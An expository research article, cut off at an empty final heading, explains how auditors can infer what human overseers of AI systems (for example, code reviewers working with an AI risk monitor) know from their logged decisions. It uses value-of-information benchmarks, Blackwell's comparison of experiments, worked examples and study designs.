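# Inferring What Human Overseers Know from Their Decisions When Auditing AI Assistance

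## The problem: decisions are visible, knowledge is not

In human oversight of AI, a person called the overseer checks an AI system's output before it takes effect and approves, rejects or overrides it. Auditors test whether the overseer improves the results, usually by comparing a log of these decisions with what later turned out to be true. But overseers often know things that the log doesn't record. Researchers in statistics, economics and computer science have therefore developed methods to infer what overseers know from their decisions. They use these methods to assess whether a human and an AI could do better together than either does alone.

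Code review is a convenient example. An AI system writes a change to a company's software, and a second AI system, the monitor, scores the change for risk. A human reviewer reads the change, looks at the score, and accepts or rejects the change. Months later, an auditor finds, for each change, its recorded features (size, files touched, test results), the monitor's score, the reviewer's decision and, at least where the change went live, whether it was faulty. The auditor wants to work out from the decisions what the reviewer knew.

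Meta runs something close to this, a model called Diff Risk Score that estimates how likely a code change is to cause a production incident. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes how the review tool puts a warning on the riskiest 5% of changes and highlights the suspect passages. Meta has also had to decide which changes need a human reviewer at all. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, by Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR, an automated system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Production incidents were one-fiftieth as common among RADAR's changes as among the rest. But RADAR takes on changes that already look safe, so the comparison is weak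 evidence about what a human reviewer would have caught in them.

The decision log is not much better evidence. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected AI-written changes to popular open-source projects, along with the related comments and test results. They found a clear technical failure in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons: the change duplicated another, had been replaced by a newer version, or had gone stale. For the remaining 33.1%, they found no reason. An auditor who assumed every rejection meant the code was faulty would misread roughly one to two thirds of them.

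Acceptances are even harder to interpret. Of the 364 merged changes in the same study, 79.1% had no visible round of feedback and no edits by the reviewer. The reviewer may have checked carefully and found nothing wrong, or nobody may have looked. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) points out that maintainers may inspect a change without commenting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that earlier studies offer only tentative guesses about whether a fast merge signals confidence or a superficial review, and whether light feedback reflects trust or inattention.

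Reviewers may do substantial work before they accept or reject a change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review AI-written and human-written changes. For AI-written changes, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, against 28.5% for human-written ones. For AI-written changes, they also put more weight on checking the project context and running the code themselves. These are self-reports of what reviewers believe they do. All of these activities produce knowledge, but the final accept or reject may be the only record of it. Rejections are also ambiguous, because 43.9% would block an AI-written change while they remained uncertain about it, against 19.4% for a human-written one. A rejection can therefore mean that the reviewer found a fault, or only that the reviewer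 could not rule one out.

### State, signal, private information, payoff

The methods share a set of terms from decision theory. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to people working with AI.

The *state* is the fact that determines whether a decision was right. In code review, the state is whether the change is faulty. A *signal* is anything observed before the decision that may bear on the state, such as the monitor's score or the size of the change. One person's decision can also be a signal for someone else, and an auditor will use the reviewer's decision in this way.

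*Private information* is information the overseer has about a case that is in neither the AI's inputs nor the auditor's records. For instance, a reviewer may remember that the billing team's nightly job depends on a quirk in the function being tidied up, a dependency nobody wrote down. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) write the recorded features as X and the private information as U. The outcome may depend on both, and the overseer sees both, but the algorithm and the auditor see only X.

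The *payoff function* scores each decision given the state. The simplest is accuracy, which gives one point for accepting a sound change or rejecting a faulty one, and zero otherwise. A team that handles payments would probably want a function that penalizes accepting a faulty change more than rejecting a sound one.

### The benchmark

With those pieces in place it is possible to say how much a signal could help. The benchmark R(V) is the best expected payoff anyone could reach by using signal V optimally. To compute it, take each value the signal can have, work out how probable each state is given that value, and choose the decision with the highest expected payoff. Then average those payoffs, weighting each value by how often it occurs. With ω for the state, d for the decision and S for the payoff function:

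R(V) = E_V [ max_d E( S(d, ω) | V ) ]

With no signal at all, the benchmark R(∅) is the payoff from the best single decision applied to every case.

Suppose the payoff is accuracy and half of all changes are faulty (far more than a real team would tolerate, but it keeps the arithmetic simple). Someone with no signal is right half the time whether they accept everything or reject everything, so R(∅) = 0.50. Now suppose they have a monitor that flags 70% of faulty changes and 30% of sound ones. Out of 100 changes, it flags 35 faulty and 15 sound, so a flagged change is faulty with probability 0.70. Of the 50 unflagged changes, 35 are sound and 15 are faulty. The best policy is to reject flagged changes and accept the rest, which is right for 70 of the 100 changes, so R(monitor) = 0.70.

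The *value of information* of a signal is how much the benchmark rises when that signal is added to what was already available. For someone with no other signal, the value of the monitor's flag is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. For someone who already has another signal W, the flag's value is R(W and flag) − R(W), which may be much smaller if W provides much of the same information.

This value depends on the payoff function as well as on the signal. Suppose the loss from missing a fault is ten times the loss from wrongly rejecting a sound change. An unflagged change is still faulty with probability 0.30, so rejecting it has the higher expected payoff. The best policy is then to reject every change, whatever the monitor reports, and the same flag has no value.

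A reviewer can also score well without any knowledge of their own. One who rejects every flagged change and accepts every other one will be right 70% of the time and will look reasonably competent in the log. But these decisions only copy the flag, so adding them to the flag leaves the benchmark at 0.70.

### Three claims about the overseer

Arguments for keeping a human check tend to conflate three claims: that the overseer has information the AI lacks, that the overseer uses it well, and that the assisted overseer outperforms both the overseer alone and the AI alone. A small extension of the example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false.

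Suppose the reviewer knows for certain whether the code is faulty in one change out of ten, thanks to something like the billing quirk, and these cases are spread evenly across faulty and sound, flagged and unflagged changes. In the other nine, the reviewer has only the monitor's flag. The ideal policy uses the private knowledge when it is available and the flag otherwise. A less disciplined reviewer also uses the private knowledge, but in a fifth of the remaining cases ignores the flag and follows a hunch no better than a coin toss.

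| Who decides, and with what | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with no signal | 0.50 |
| Reviewer without the monitor | 0.55 |
| Monitor's flag alone | 0.70 |
| Reviewer with the flag, sometimes following hunches | 0.694 |
| Best use of the flag and the reviewer's knowledge | 0.73 |

The reviewer has information the monitor lacks, which adds 0.03 beyond the flag. The reviewer's hunches subtract slightly more than that, so the assisted reviewer scores a little below the monitor alone.

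Removing the check would throw away something useful for getting the decision right if, and only if, the overseer has information the AI lacks. The check may also have other purposes, such as accountability. Poor accuracy doesn't show that the overseer lacks such information, which matters because experts have a long record of being less accurate than simple statistical rules. In an example from Alur and colleagues, the outcome is X + U plus some noise. An algorithm that sees only X predicts X. The expert sees both X and U but registers only whether each is positive or negative, with some random error on top. Under some ordinary distributions, the algorithm is much more accurate than the expert. The expert's predictions still carry information about the sign of U, which no algorithm trained on X alone can recover. Another expert, who registers only the sign of X, may also be less accurate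 than the algorithm, but removing that expert would lose nothing, so comparing accuracy can't reliably distinguish the two experts. If the overseer does have useful information, a manager has options besides keeping the check as it is. For example, somebody could document the billing quirk so that the monitor can read about it too.

People can have useful information and still use it poorly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without an AI's predictions. The AI saw only the image. Access to the history reduced the radiologists' average deviation from an expert panel's diagnoses by 4.0%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. Access to the AI did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the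 AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. A statistical combination of the radiologists' unaided reports and the AI's predictions beat the AI, scoring 0.88 against 0.85 on a measure of ranking accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The radiologists mostly failed to combine the two this well themselves. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, which double-counted evidence from the same image. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019, so the size of these gaps is dated, but the double counting could arise with any model that reads the same image as the human.

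Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) express this kind of failure as a formula in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. The benefit of AI assistance equals the value of the AI's information beyond what the human already knows, minus a behavioural penalty for using it imperfectly. When the penalty exceeds that value, assistance makes decisions worse. For someone deciding about a human check, a large penalty is a reason to consider training, a different interface or dividing cases between the human and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that, unless radiologists could correct their mistakes, the best division gave most cases to either a radiologist without AI or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI.

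The remaining claim is that the assisted overseer outperforms both the unaided human and the AI alone, which is called *complementarity*. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) states it as two inequalities. The final decision must be correct more often than the human's unaided judgment, and also more often than the AI's. If only the first holds, the result is augmentation. The difference is easy to miss in practice. A pilot study that compared reviewers with and without the monitor would show the hunch-following reviewer's accuracy rising from 0.55 to 0.694. The team would probably call the tool a success, even though letting the monitor decide would be marginally more accurate.

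The performance case for human checks, as they actually operate, depends on complementarity, which is the claim with the weakest record. According to MIT Sloan's account of a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, human-AI combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the human or AI alone. More recent evidence from oversight tasks is similar. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments on 3,957 items, including deceptive model outputs and unsafe plans by AI agents. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of items and the AI on 65.3%. The committees were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of items, so choosing perfectly between the two answers would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. Some of that gap is luck, since on a question with two options a coin toss is right on half of the AI's errors. The methods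 they tried captured little of the gap, and across 260 configurations, choosing between the human and AI answers averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

An auditor with a decision log would like to assess all three claims, but the log contains no direct measurement of what the overseer knew. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses a person's decisions as a proxy for their unrecorded knowledge. This assumes *revelation through action*, meaning that whatever information a person uses shows up in their decisions, which is a strong assumption when the decision is a single accept or reject.

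## When a decision can stand in for what the overseer knows

A reviewer's decisions can reveal what they know in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the information a reviewer uses affects their decisions, so with enough cases an auditor will see that the decisions help to predict the state. This is enough to show that the reviewer has information the monitor lacks. Working out how well the reviewer and monitor could do together requires the stronger sense, in which the decision captures everything the reviewer used, so an auditor who has the decision doesn't need the information behind it.

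*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo and colleagues) argues that if people use a piece of information, it "should eventually reveal itself" in how their decisions vary from case to case. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) had already made this assumption in almost the same words. The assumption is close to the modest sense. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo and colleagues) goes further and assumes that a decision "approximately summarizes" the information behind it, citing signalling models in economics, particularly Michael Spence's work on job markets.

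The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) credits Spence with showing that informed people may have reason to take visible, costly actions that credibly signal what they know. A textbook chapter, *Signalling*, gives a small version of the model in which workers know their own ability and employers don't. Each worker chooses whether to get an education, which costs less able workers more. If only able workers find it worth the cost, employers can infer ability from education. But the model also has a pooling equilibrium, in which neither type of worker gets an education and employers learn nothing from the choice.

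The analogy with code review is loose. A reviewer's decision reflects what she knows only because she wants to get it right, and she gives up nothing to convince an auditor. But pooling applies readily to code review. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty, and the reviewer notices something that raises the chance that this one is faulty to 10%. If she cares only about accuracy, she still accepts it. She took account of what she noticed, but the log is the same as if she had noticed nothing. Where most changes are sound, the log could miss much of what reviewers know.

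### Sufficient statistics and garblings

In statistics, a *sufficient statistic* is a summary of a signal that keeps everything relevant to the state. The usual example is a probability. Two code changes may look nothing alike, but if everything the reviewer has seen puts each at a 30% chance of being faulty, that probability is all she needs to decide whether to accept either one. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that replacing an observation with such a summary leaves the attainable payoffs unchanged in every decision problem.

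A *garbling* is a signal made from another by discarding detail or adding noise. If v is the original signal, d the garbled one and ω the state, then

P(d | ω) = Σ_v P(d | v) · P(v | ω)

The key condition is that P(d | v) doesn't depend on ω. Whoever or whatever produces d may use randomness, but has no information about the truth beyond v. A monitor's explanation of its own score is a garbling of this kind, since the monitor computes the explanation from the code and the score. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation can't raise the benchmark for someone who already has both the code and the score. It may still help an actual person, who might never have worked out what the code implied.

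Blackwell showed that a signal is worth at least as much as any garbling of it, whatever the payoff function, because someone who has the original can always produce the garbled version and act on that. For problems with two states, such as faulty and sound, he also proved the converse. If one signal is worth at least as much as another under every payoff function, the other is equivalent to a garbling of it.

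A reviewer's decision is a garbling of her information, because she forms it from what she has seen, possibly with some carelessness. So R(decision) can't exceed R(information). This also holds when the monitor's flag is added to both. If her decisions improve on the monitor, we can therefore fairly safely conclude that, sampling error aside, her information improves on it by at least as much. This finding doesn't settle how much more her information could add.

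### A reviewer with three impressions

In this example, half of 1,000 changes are faulty. The reviewer reads each change before seeing the monitor's flag and forms an impression of its risk as low, middle or high. The chances of these impressions are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for a faulty change, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a sound one. She rejects a change if her impression is middle or high. As before, the monitor flags 70% of faulty changes and 30% of sound ones. Its flags are independent of her impression given the state (faulty or sound), meaning that among faulty changes, and likewise among sound ones, her impression doesn't help predict whether the monitor flags a change.

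| Impression | Monitor | Faulty | Sound | Best decision | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No flag | 15 | 210 | Accept | 210 |
| Low | Flag | 35 | 90 | Accept | 90 |
| Middle | No flag | 45 | 105 | Accept | 105 |
| Middle | Flag | 105 | 45 | Reject | 105 |
| High | No flag | 90 | 35 | Reject | 90 |
| High | Flag | 210 | 15 | Reject | 210 |

The last column adds up to 810, so R(impression and monitor) = 0.81.

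Without the monitor, a low impression covers 50 faulty and 300 sound changes, a middle one 150 of each, and a high one 300 faulty and 50 sound. The best possible rule gets 300 + 150 + 300 = 750 of the 1,000 changes right, so R(impression) = 0.75. The reviewer's own rule does equally well, correctly rejecting 450 faulty changes and accepting 300 sound ones, and R(decision) is also 0.75. So far, the decision looks like a perfect stand-in for the impression.

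The auditor now combines the logged decision with the flag. The changes the overseer accepted are all low-impression ones, and the best policy is to accept them whether or not the monitor flagged them, which gets 300 right. Of the changes she rejected and the monitor flagged, 315 are faulty and 60 are sound, so rejecting them all is best and gets 315 right. Of the changes she rejected and the monitor did not flag, 135 are faulty and 140 are sound. The auditor cannot tell these apart, so accepting them all is best and gets 140 right. The total is 755, so R(decision and monitor) = 0.755.

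The monitor alone scores 0.70. The reviewer's impression adds 0.81 − 0.70 = 0.11 to that, but the auditor, using her decisions, measures 0.755 − 0.70 = 0.055, half the true gain. The relative error is much larger when the auditor measures what the monitor adds to the reviewer's knowledge. The true gain is 0.81 − 0.75 = 0.06, but the auditor measures 0.755 − 0.75 = 0.005, a twelfth of that.

All of the loss comes from the 275 changes that she rejected and the monitor did not flag. Some of them gave her a high impression, which puts the odds of a fault at 6 to 1, and the others gave her a middle impression, which puts the odds at even. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by 3/7. The odds become 18 to 7 for the high-impression changes, which still favours rejecting them, and 3 to 7 for the middle-impression ones, which favours accepting them. The difference between the two impressions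 matters only once the monitor's result is known. When the reviewer decided, rejecting was right in either case, so her decision doesn't show which impression she had.

Comparing error rates shows the same loss without the monitor. Blackwell (1953) notes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that, when there are two states, signals can be compared by their two kinds of error. Someone who knew the reviewer's impression could reject only the high-risk changes, which would catch 60% of faults and wrongly reject 10% of sound changes. Someone who knew only her decisions could also limit wrongful rejections to 10% by upholding a random quarter of her rejections, but would then catch only 22.5% of faults. The impression and the decision allow equal accuracy when half of changes are faulty, but the impression is much more useful to a team that must avoid blocking sound work.

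### A disputed upper bound

*Explanations are a Means to an End* gives a procedure for cases where people may have private information. Guo and colleagues compute the benchmark twice, first from the AI's inputs alone and then with the human decision added. If adding the decision raises the benchmark, they call the higher value "the appropriate upper bound" on performance.

If we apply this to the example, with the monitor's flag as the only other information, adding the decision raises the benchmark from 0.70 to 0.755, so 0.755 would be the upper bound. But a reviewer who rejects when her impression is high, accepts when it is low and follows the flag when it is middling will be right 81% of the time. Using only what she knows, she exceeds the supposed bound by 5.5 percentage points.

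Anyone who has only the flag and the logged decision, such as a program that merges the two, can achieve at most 0.755. The reviewer still has her impression when the flag arrives, so the best use of her impression and the flag would achieve at least 0.755. The paper's wording leaves some room for this, since an approximate summary gives only an approximate bound. But the approximation can be exact for the decision on its own and poor once the decision is combined with something else, which is usually the point of the audit.

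This could easily lead to a bad decision about the tool. A manager who hears that the monitor can add at most half a percentage point to reviewers' accuracy will probably not show it to them, even though it could have added six points. If the team does run a trial and assisted reviewers score reliably above the bound, the auditor will know that the bound was wrong because the reviewers' earlier decisions did not reflect everything they knew.

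### When the stand-in works

A plain accept or reject can stand in for the reviewer's information under fairly narrow conditions. She must use her information optimally, for the same payoff function that the auditor uses, and nobody can intend to combine her decision with another signal. Copying her decisions then earns as much as the best use of her information, so R(decision) is at least R(information). By Blackwell's result it can't be more, so the two are equal. This is why both came to 0.75.

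A different payoff function breaks the equality. Suppose the auditor considers wrongly rejecting a sound change twice as bad as accepting a faulty one, and counts the latter as a loss of 1. Someone who knew the impressions would accept everything except the high-risk changes, for a total loss of 300 over the 1,000 changes. With only the decisions, the auditor can do no better than follow them, for a loss of 450. The reviewer drew the line between accepting and rejecting in the wrong place for this auditor, and the log doesn't contain the impressions needed to move it. The same problem arises when the reviewer's preferences differ from the auditor's. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, shows that an analyst can recover both beliefs and preferences of this kind from choices, but needs either choices under two sets of information, one strictly richer than the other, or prior knowledge of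 how the person's signals work.

An auditor who wants to combine the reviewer's judgment with another signal, or to consider several payoff functions, needs a graded report. Blackwell's theorems on combined experiments imply that a probability of fault can replace the reviewer's information without loss, provided that the other signal is independent of that information given the state.

An example from Guo and colleagues shows why the proviso matters. It has two random bits, and the state depends on whether they differ. In code review, the reviewer might know which date format the nightly billing job expects, while the monitor knows which format the change writes. If both formats are equally common in both places, and a mismatch is a fault, each party alone can honestly give only a 50% chance of a fault for every change. Together they could identify every fault. An auditor who collected honest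 probabilities from the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had nothing to contribute.

*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) works out when one signal is more valuable than another regardless of preferences and of what other signals are available. Every value of the better signal must either reveal the state or determine the value of the other signal. A decision that meets this condition is safe to use alongside any other signal. In the three-impression example, an acceptance meets it because the overseer accepts only when her impression is low. A rejection does not, because it could come from a middle or a high impression and doesn't settle whether the change is faulty. With finer impressions and the same two decisions, acceptances would fail as well.

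### When old information looks new

In the cases so far, the auditor has underestimated what the monitor adds to the reviewer, but the auditor overestimates it when the reviewer has information and doesn't use it well.

Suppose the only useful information on the overseer's screen is a set of test results, and that the tests fail for 70% of faulty changes and 30% of sound ones. She follows the tests half the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Her decisions are right 60% of the time, so R(decision) = 0.60. Someone with both her decisions and the test results would follow the tests and score 0.70. The auditor therefore finds that the tests add 0.10 beyond her decisions, even though they add nothing beyond what she had already seen.

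One such case comes from data on deepfakes, which are videos altered by AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people watched videos and judged whether they were genuine. Researchers had labelled each video for seven features, including whether a face in it flickered. Viewers could see the flicker, but it still had considerable value beyond their judgments. It had less value beyond the AI's predictions, which suggests that the AI made better use of it than the viewers did.

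This is intentional, because the measure is meant to find information that somebody could exploit better, explicitly including information that a person has but hasn't fully integrated. But an auditor asking what the overseer knows needs to distinguish information the overseer lacks from information the overseer has but hasn't fully integrated, and the measured value is the same in both cases. If viewers couldn't see the flicker, the remedy would be to show it to them. If they saw it but didn't realise what it meant, they need training or an interface that points it out.

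The amount that a reviewer's decisions add to the monitor can therefore only understate what her information adds. The amount that the monitor adds to her decisions can differ in either direction from what it adds to her information. It can be too low because the decisions are coarse, or too high because she wasted information she had. Both errors can occur in the same log, and they may not cancel.

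### Asking for more than a decision

The simplest remedy is to ask the reviewer for a probability. In the worked example, she would report a 14% chance of a fault for a low impression, 50% for a middle one and 86% for a high one. An auditor with these reports would calculate R(report and monitor) as 0.81, the correct value. The reviewer doesn't need to be well calibrated. If she consistently reported 5%, 40% and 60% instead, the auditor could use past outcomes to learn the actual chance of a fault for each number. The auditor loses information when the reviewer gives the same number to cases she can tell apart. In this example, asking her to choose between low, middle and high would work just as well.

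People asked for a number may not answer honestly, so researchers often score the answers in a way that rewards honesty. In the deepfake experiment, viewers reported their belief that a video was fake in steps of one percentage point. Guo and colleagues scored those reports with 1 − (ω − d)², where ω is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine video, and d is the reported probability. Someone who believes a video is 70% likely to be fake gets the highest expected score by reporting 70%. Under a rule that rewards only being on the right side of 50%, viewers would gain nothing by distinguishing 70% from 95%.

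In the later analysis of the same data, Guo and colleagues found that the viewers' reports contained about 15% of the total value of the available information, compared with about 65% for the AI's predictions. The viewers had 101 possible answers to choose from, so coarse reporting is unlikely to be the main reason their share was so low. They probably either missed the relevant features or didn't know how to interpret them, which finer reports can't fix.

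Written reasons can carry information that a probability leaves out. In the billing example, a reviewer who wrote "the nightly job expects the old format" would supply what the monitor lacked, even though her estimate of the risk was an uninformative 50%. Guo and colleagues used text in this way in a demonstration with chest X-rays, where radiologists' written reports were the human decisions and the results of two blood tests were the state. For each of five AI models, the reports and the model added value to each other. In the paper on explanations, Guo and colleagues used reports from the same database but first applied rules that turned each report into a yes or no on whether to perform a biopsy. This garbling makes the analysis easier but discards whatever else the radiologist wrote about the patient.

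Text is harder to analyse because almost every comment is unique. If each comment appears once in the data, an auditor who looks up what happened after that comment will appear to predict perfectly. Guo and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar signals and checking the result on cases that played no part in the grouping. The grouping discards detail again, so the auditor needs enough data to keep the groups fairly small. Reviewers also write down only what they think is worth mentioning, which is often nothing when they accept a change.

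The remaining remedy, which has the strongest theory behind it, keeps the reviewer's choices simple but varies what is at stake. Lu (2016), in *Random Choice and Private Information*, considers an analyst who sees a person's choices but not the private information behind them, so the choices look random. He proves that the analyst can work out from the pattern of choices exactly how often the person holds each belief. An earlier version with the same title (Lu, 2015) shows that choices between pairs of options are enough. Neither result tells the analyst what the person believed about a particular case.

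Lu's main tool is an option with a fixed payoff. Suppose a reviewer earns 1 point for accepting a sound change and nothing for accepting a faulty one, but can instead hand the change to a colleague for a guaranteed t points. She accepts whenever she thinks the chance that the change is sound is greater than t. Depending on which of her three impressions she has, that chance is 86%, 50% or 14%. When t is 0.9, she accepts nothing. At 0.7 she accepts the 35% of changes that gave her a low impression, at 0.3 she accepts 65%, and at 0.1 she accepts everything. The values of t at which the share she accepts jumps are her beliefs, and the size of each jump is how often she holds that belief. An ordinary log records decisions at only one level of stakes, so it shows the share she accepts at only one value of t.

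The same choices also give the value of her information. Suppose she can accept, reject or hand the change over, and earns 1 point for a correct accept or reject. If t is below 0.5, she always decides for herself. Between 0.5 and 0.86, she does so for the 70% of changes that gave her a low or high impression, and above 0.86 she never does. If we plot the share of changes she decides herself against t, the area under the curve is 0.5 + 0.357 × 0.7 = 0.75, which equals R(impression). Lu proves that this works in general, and that a better-informed person's choices are more spread out, in a precise sense. A reviewer with no information would think every change in the example had a 50% chance of being sound, and would switch from accepting none to accepting all as t passed 0.5.

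A reviewer's choices reveal what she believes, which may be wrong. A reviewer with strong but baseless hunches would produce the same curve as one who knew. Lu therefore adds a test that compares choices across the actual states to see whether the beliefs match the frequencies. In code review, the auditor could assign the stakes at random and draw separate curves for flagged and unflagged changes, and for faulty and sound ones. Those four curves would show how the reviewer's beliefs agree with both the monitor and the truth, which the auditor needs to calculate R(belief and monitor).

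Lu's result is hard to apply in practice. It assumes that the analyst has all the relevant choice data, and Lu leaves partial data to future research. It also assumes that the person has the same information whatever the stakes. A reviewer who stands to lose more by accepting a faulty change will probably read it more carefully, so her choices at different stakes would reflect different amounts of knowledge. Few companies would want to randomly vary how much their reviewers stand to lose from a change that breaks the payment system. An auditor who can't vary the stakes may still be able to compare two information sources. *Comparison of Decisions under Unknown Experiments* (Caplin and Martin, 2021) gives a condition on two sets of decisions under which every information source that could explain one set is worth more than every source that could explain the other. When the condition fails,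 the decisions alone don't show which source was better.

A simpler variant may be more realistic. Before seeing the monitor's result, the reviewer could state on the review form what she would do if the monitor flagged the change and what she would do if it didn't. She should accept either way if her impression is low, reject either way if it is high, and reject only a flagged change if it is in the middle. Her two answers identify which of the three impressions she has, so the auditor recovers the full 0.81 without asking her for a probability. This works only if she knows roughly how reliable the monitor is. A reviewer who trusts it too much will say she would follow the flag when she shouldn't, and the auditor will again find it hard to tell a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it.

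## Collecting decisions and outcomes that can support the inference

### Deciding before the AI's output appears

The calculations so far used decisions that the reviewer made before she saw the monitor's flag. An ordinary log contains only the decision she made afterwards, which mixes her information with the monitor's. If the reviewer with three impressions follows the flag, her logged decisions will add no information beyond it. Decisions she made beforehand would have raised the benchmark from 0.70 to 0.755.

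An auditor can also credit a reviewer with knowledge that came from the monitor. This happens when the reviewer sees a detailed risk score but the log records only whether the change was flagged. If she rejects the highest-scoring flagged changes without opening them, her decisions will help predict which flagged changes are faulty, and she will appear to have private information. The log therefore has to include everything the AI showed her.

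Asking people to ignore the AI doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Accurate AI predictions made them more accurate even when the experimenters had told them to ignore the predictions.

The usual solution is to have each person decide twice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a standard version called the judge-advisor system, in which a participant makes a prediction, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final prediction. The difference between the two predictions shows how far the participant moved after the advice. An auditor also needs the initial prediction for the benchmark, so *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to it.

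Committing to a decision before seeing the AI's output can change the final decision. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output immediately, while others had to make a provisional diagnosis first. Those who diagnosed first agreed less with the AI, whether or not it was right, and rarely revised their diagnoses.

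In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) found nearly the opposite with 130 people and two well-known brain teasers. People who could attempt each puzzle before consulting ChatGPT used about twice as many of the available prompts as people who had ChatGPT from the start. Their final answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 49% for those with immediate access and 33% for those with no AI. But the prompts always produced correct answers, so using more of them was bound to help, whereas the radiologists' AI made mistakes. It's hard to predict from these two experiments which way the effect would go in code review.

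Another problem with before-and-after comparisons is that a second look can improve people's answers even without the AI's help. The people who attempted the puzzles first improved from 38% to 67%, but some of them might have improved anyway by thinking again. Guo and colleagues partly avoid this problem in an experiment that asked 421 people to price 12 houses each, then revise their guesses with help from one of two AI models, assigned at random. The models were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the participants couldn't interpret. Participants' average percentage error fell by 6.24 points with that model and by 5.96 with the other. The second look may explain part of both improvements, but it can't explain the difference between them, because everyone had one.

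Randomly assigning the assistance avoids the second look. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw a risk assessment tool's recommendation in a random subset of cases. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases where it was withheld and 25% where it was provided, but the error rate did not improve. The tool is a fixed formula based on nine facts about the defendant, so the result is weak evidence about current AI systems.

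This design gives the auditor unassisted decisions without asking anyone to decide twice. The monitor can score every change, including those where the reviewer never sees the score. For those changes, the auditor can compare the reviewer's own decision with the monitor's output. However, the auditor has no case that the same person decided both with and without help.

The design depends on two assumptions that could easily fail in code review. The first is that showing the recommendation affects the outcome only through the reviewer's decision. This fails if the programmer responsible for the change also sees the flag and fixes the code. The second is that showing the recommendation in one case doesn't affect decisions in other cases. A reviewer who notices that the monitor keeps flagging database changes may start to scrutinise them even when she has no score. Ben-Michael and colleagues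 restricted their analysis to first arrests to make such spillover less likely.

A team with enough changes to review could randomly divide them into three groups. In the first, the reviewer never sees the monitor; in the second, she decides before seeing it; and in the third, she sees it from the start. The first group provides unassisted decisions, and comparing the other two shows whether deciding first affects the final decision.

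Deciding independently of the AI may also work better. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which a person accepts or rejects the AI's advice, with one that collects the human's and the AI's judgments separately and has a second human break ties. Collecting judgments separately did better in all 10 datasets. A team that worked this way would routinely collect unassisted human decisions.

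### Who gets which case

Suppose two reviewers each receive 500 changes and read none of them. One covers the payments code, where 30% of changes are faulty, and rejects every change. The other covers internal tools, where 10% are faulty, and approves every change.

If the log doesn't record the queue, an auditor will see that 30% of rejected changes were faulty, compared with only 10% of accepted ones. The decisions predict faults, and they will still do so after the auditor accounts for the monitor's score, unless the score already reflects the difference between the queues. The decisions also appear useful. Suppose the penalty is 4 points for missing a fault and 1 point for rejecting a sound change. Across the 1,000 changes, the total penalty is 800 points for either accepting everything or rejecting everything. Following the two reviewers reduces it to 550 points, with 350 from rejecting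 sound payments changes and 200 from accepting faulty internal ones.

The reviewers' decisions do contain information, but it comes from whoever sorted the changes into queues. The team could get all of it by telling the monitor which queue a change came from. Neither reviewer's decisions vary within a queue, so their apparent expertise disappears once the auditor records the queue.

The data usually show signs of this problem. Reviewers' queues may differ in their average risk score or in the files their changes affect. The link between decisions and faults may also weaken sharply when the auditor compares only changes that the same person reviewed. But knowing the reviewer isn't always enough, because one person may cover two queues, or become stricter just before a release, when rushed changes are more likely to be faulty.

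The best protection is to assign changes to reviewers at random within each queue. If the team had shuffled all 1,000 changes before dividing them, about 20% of each reviewer's changes would have been faulty, and the decisions would have predicted nothing. Some institutions already do something similar. New York City, for example, assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, and Rambachan (2021) uses this in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. He also analyses each judge separately, because pooling the judges would require assuming that they have the same preferences and the same private information.

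### Outcomes that nobody observes

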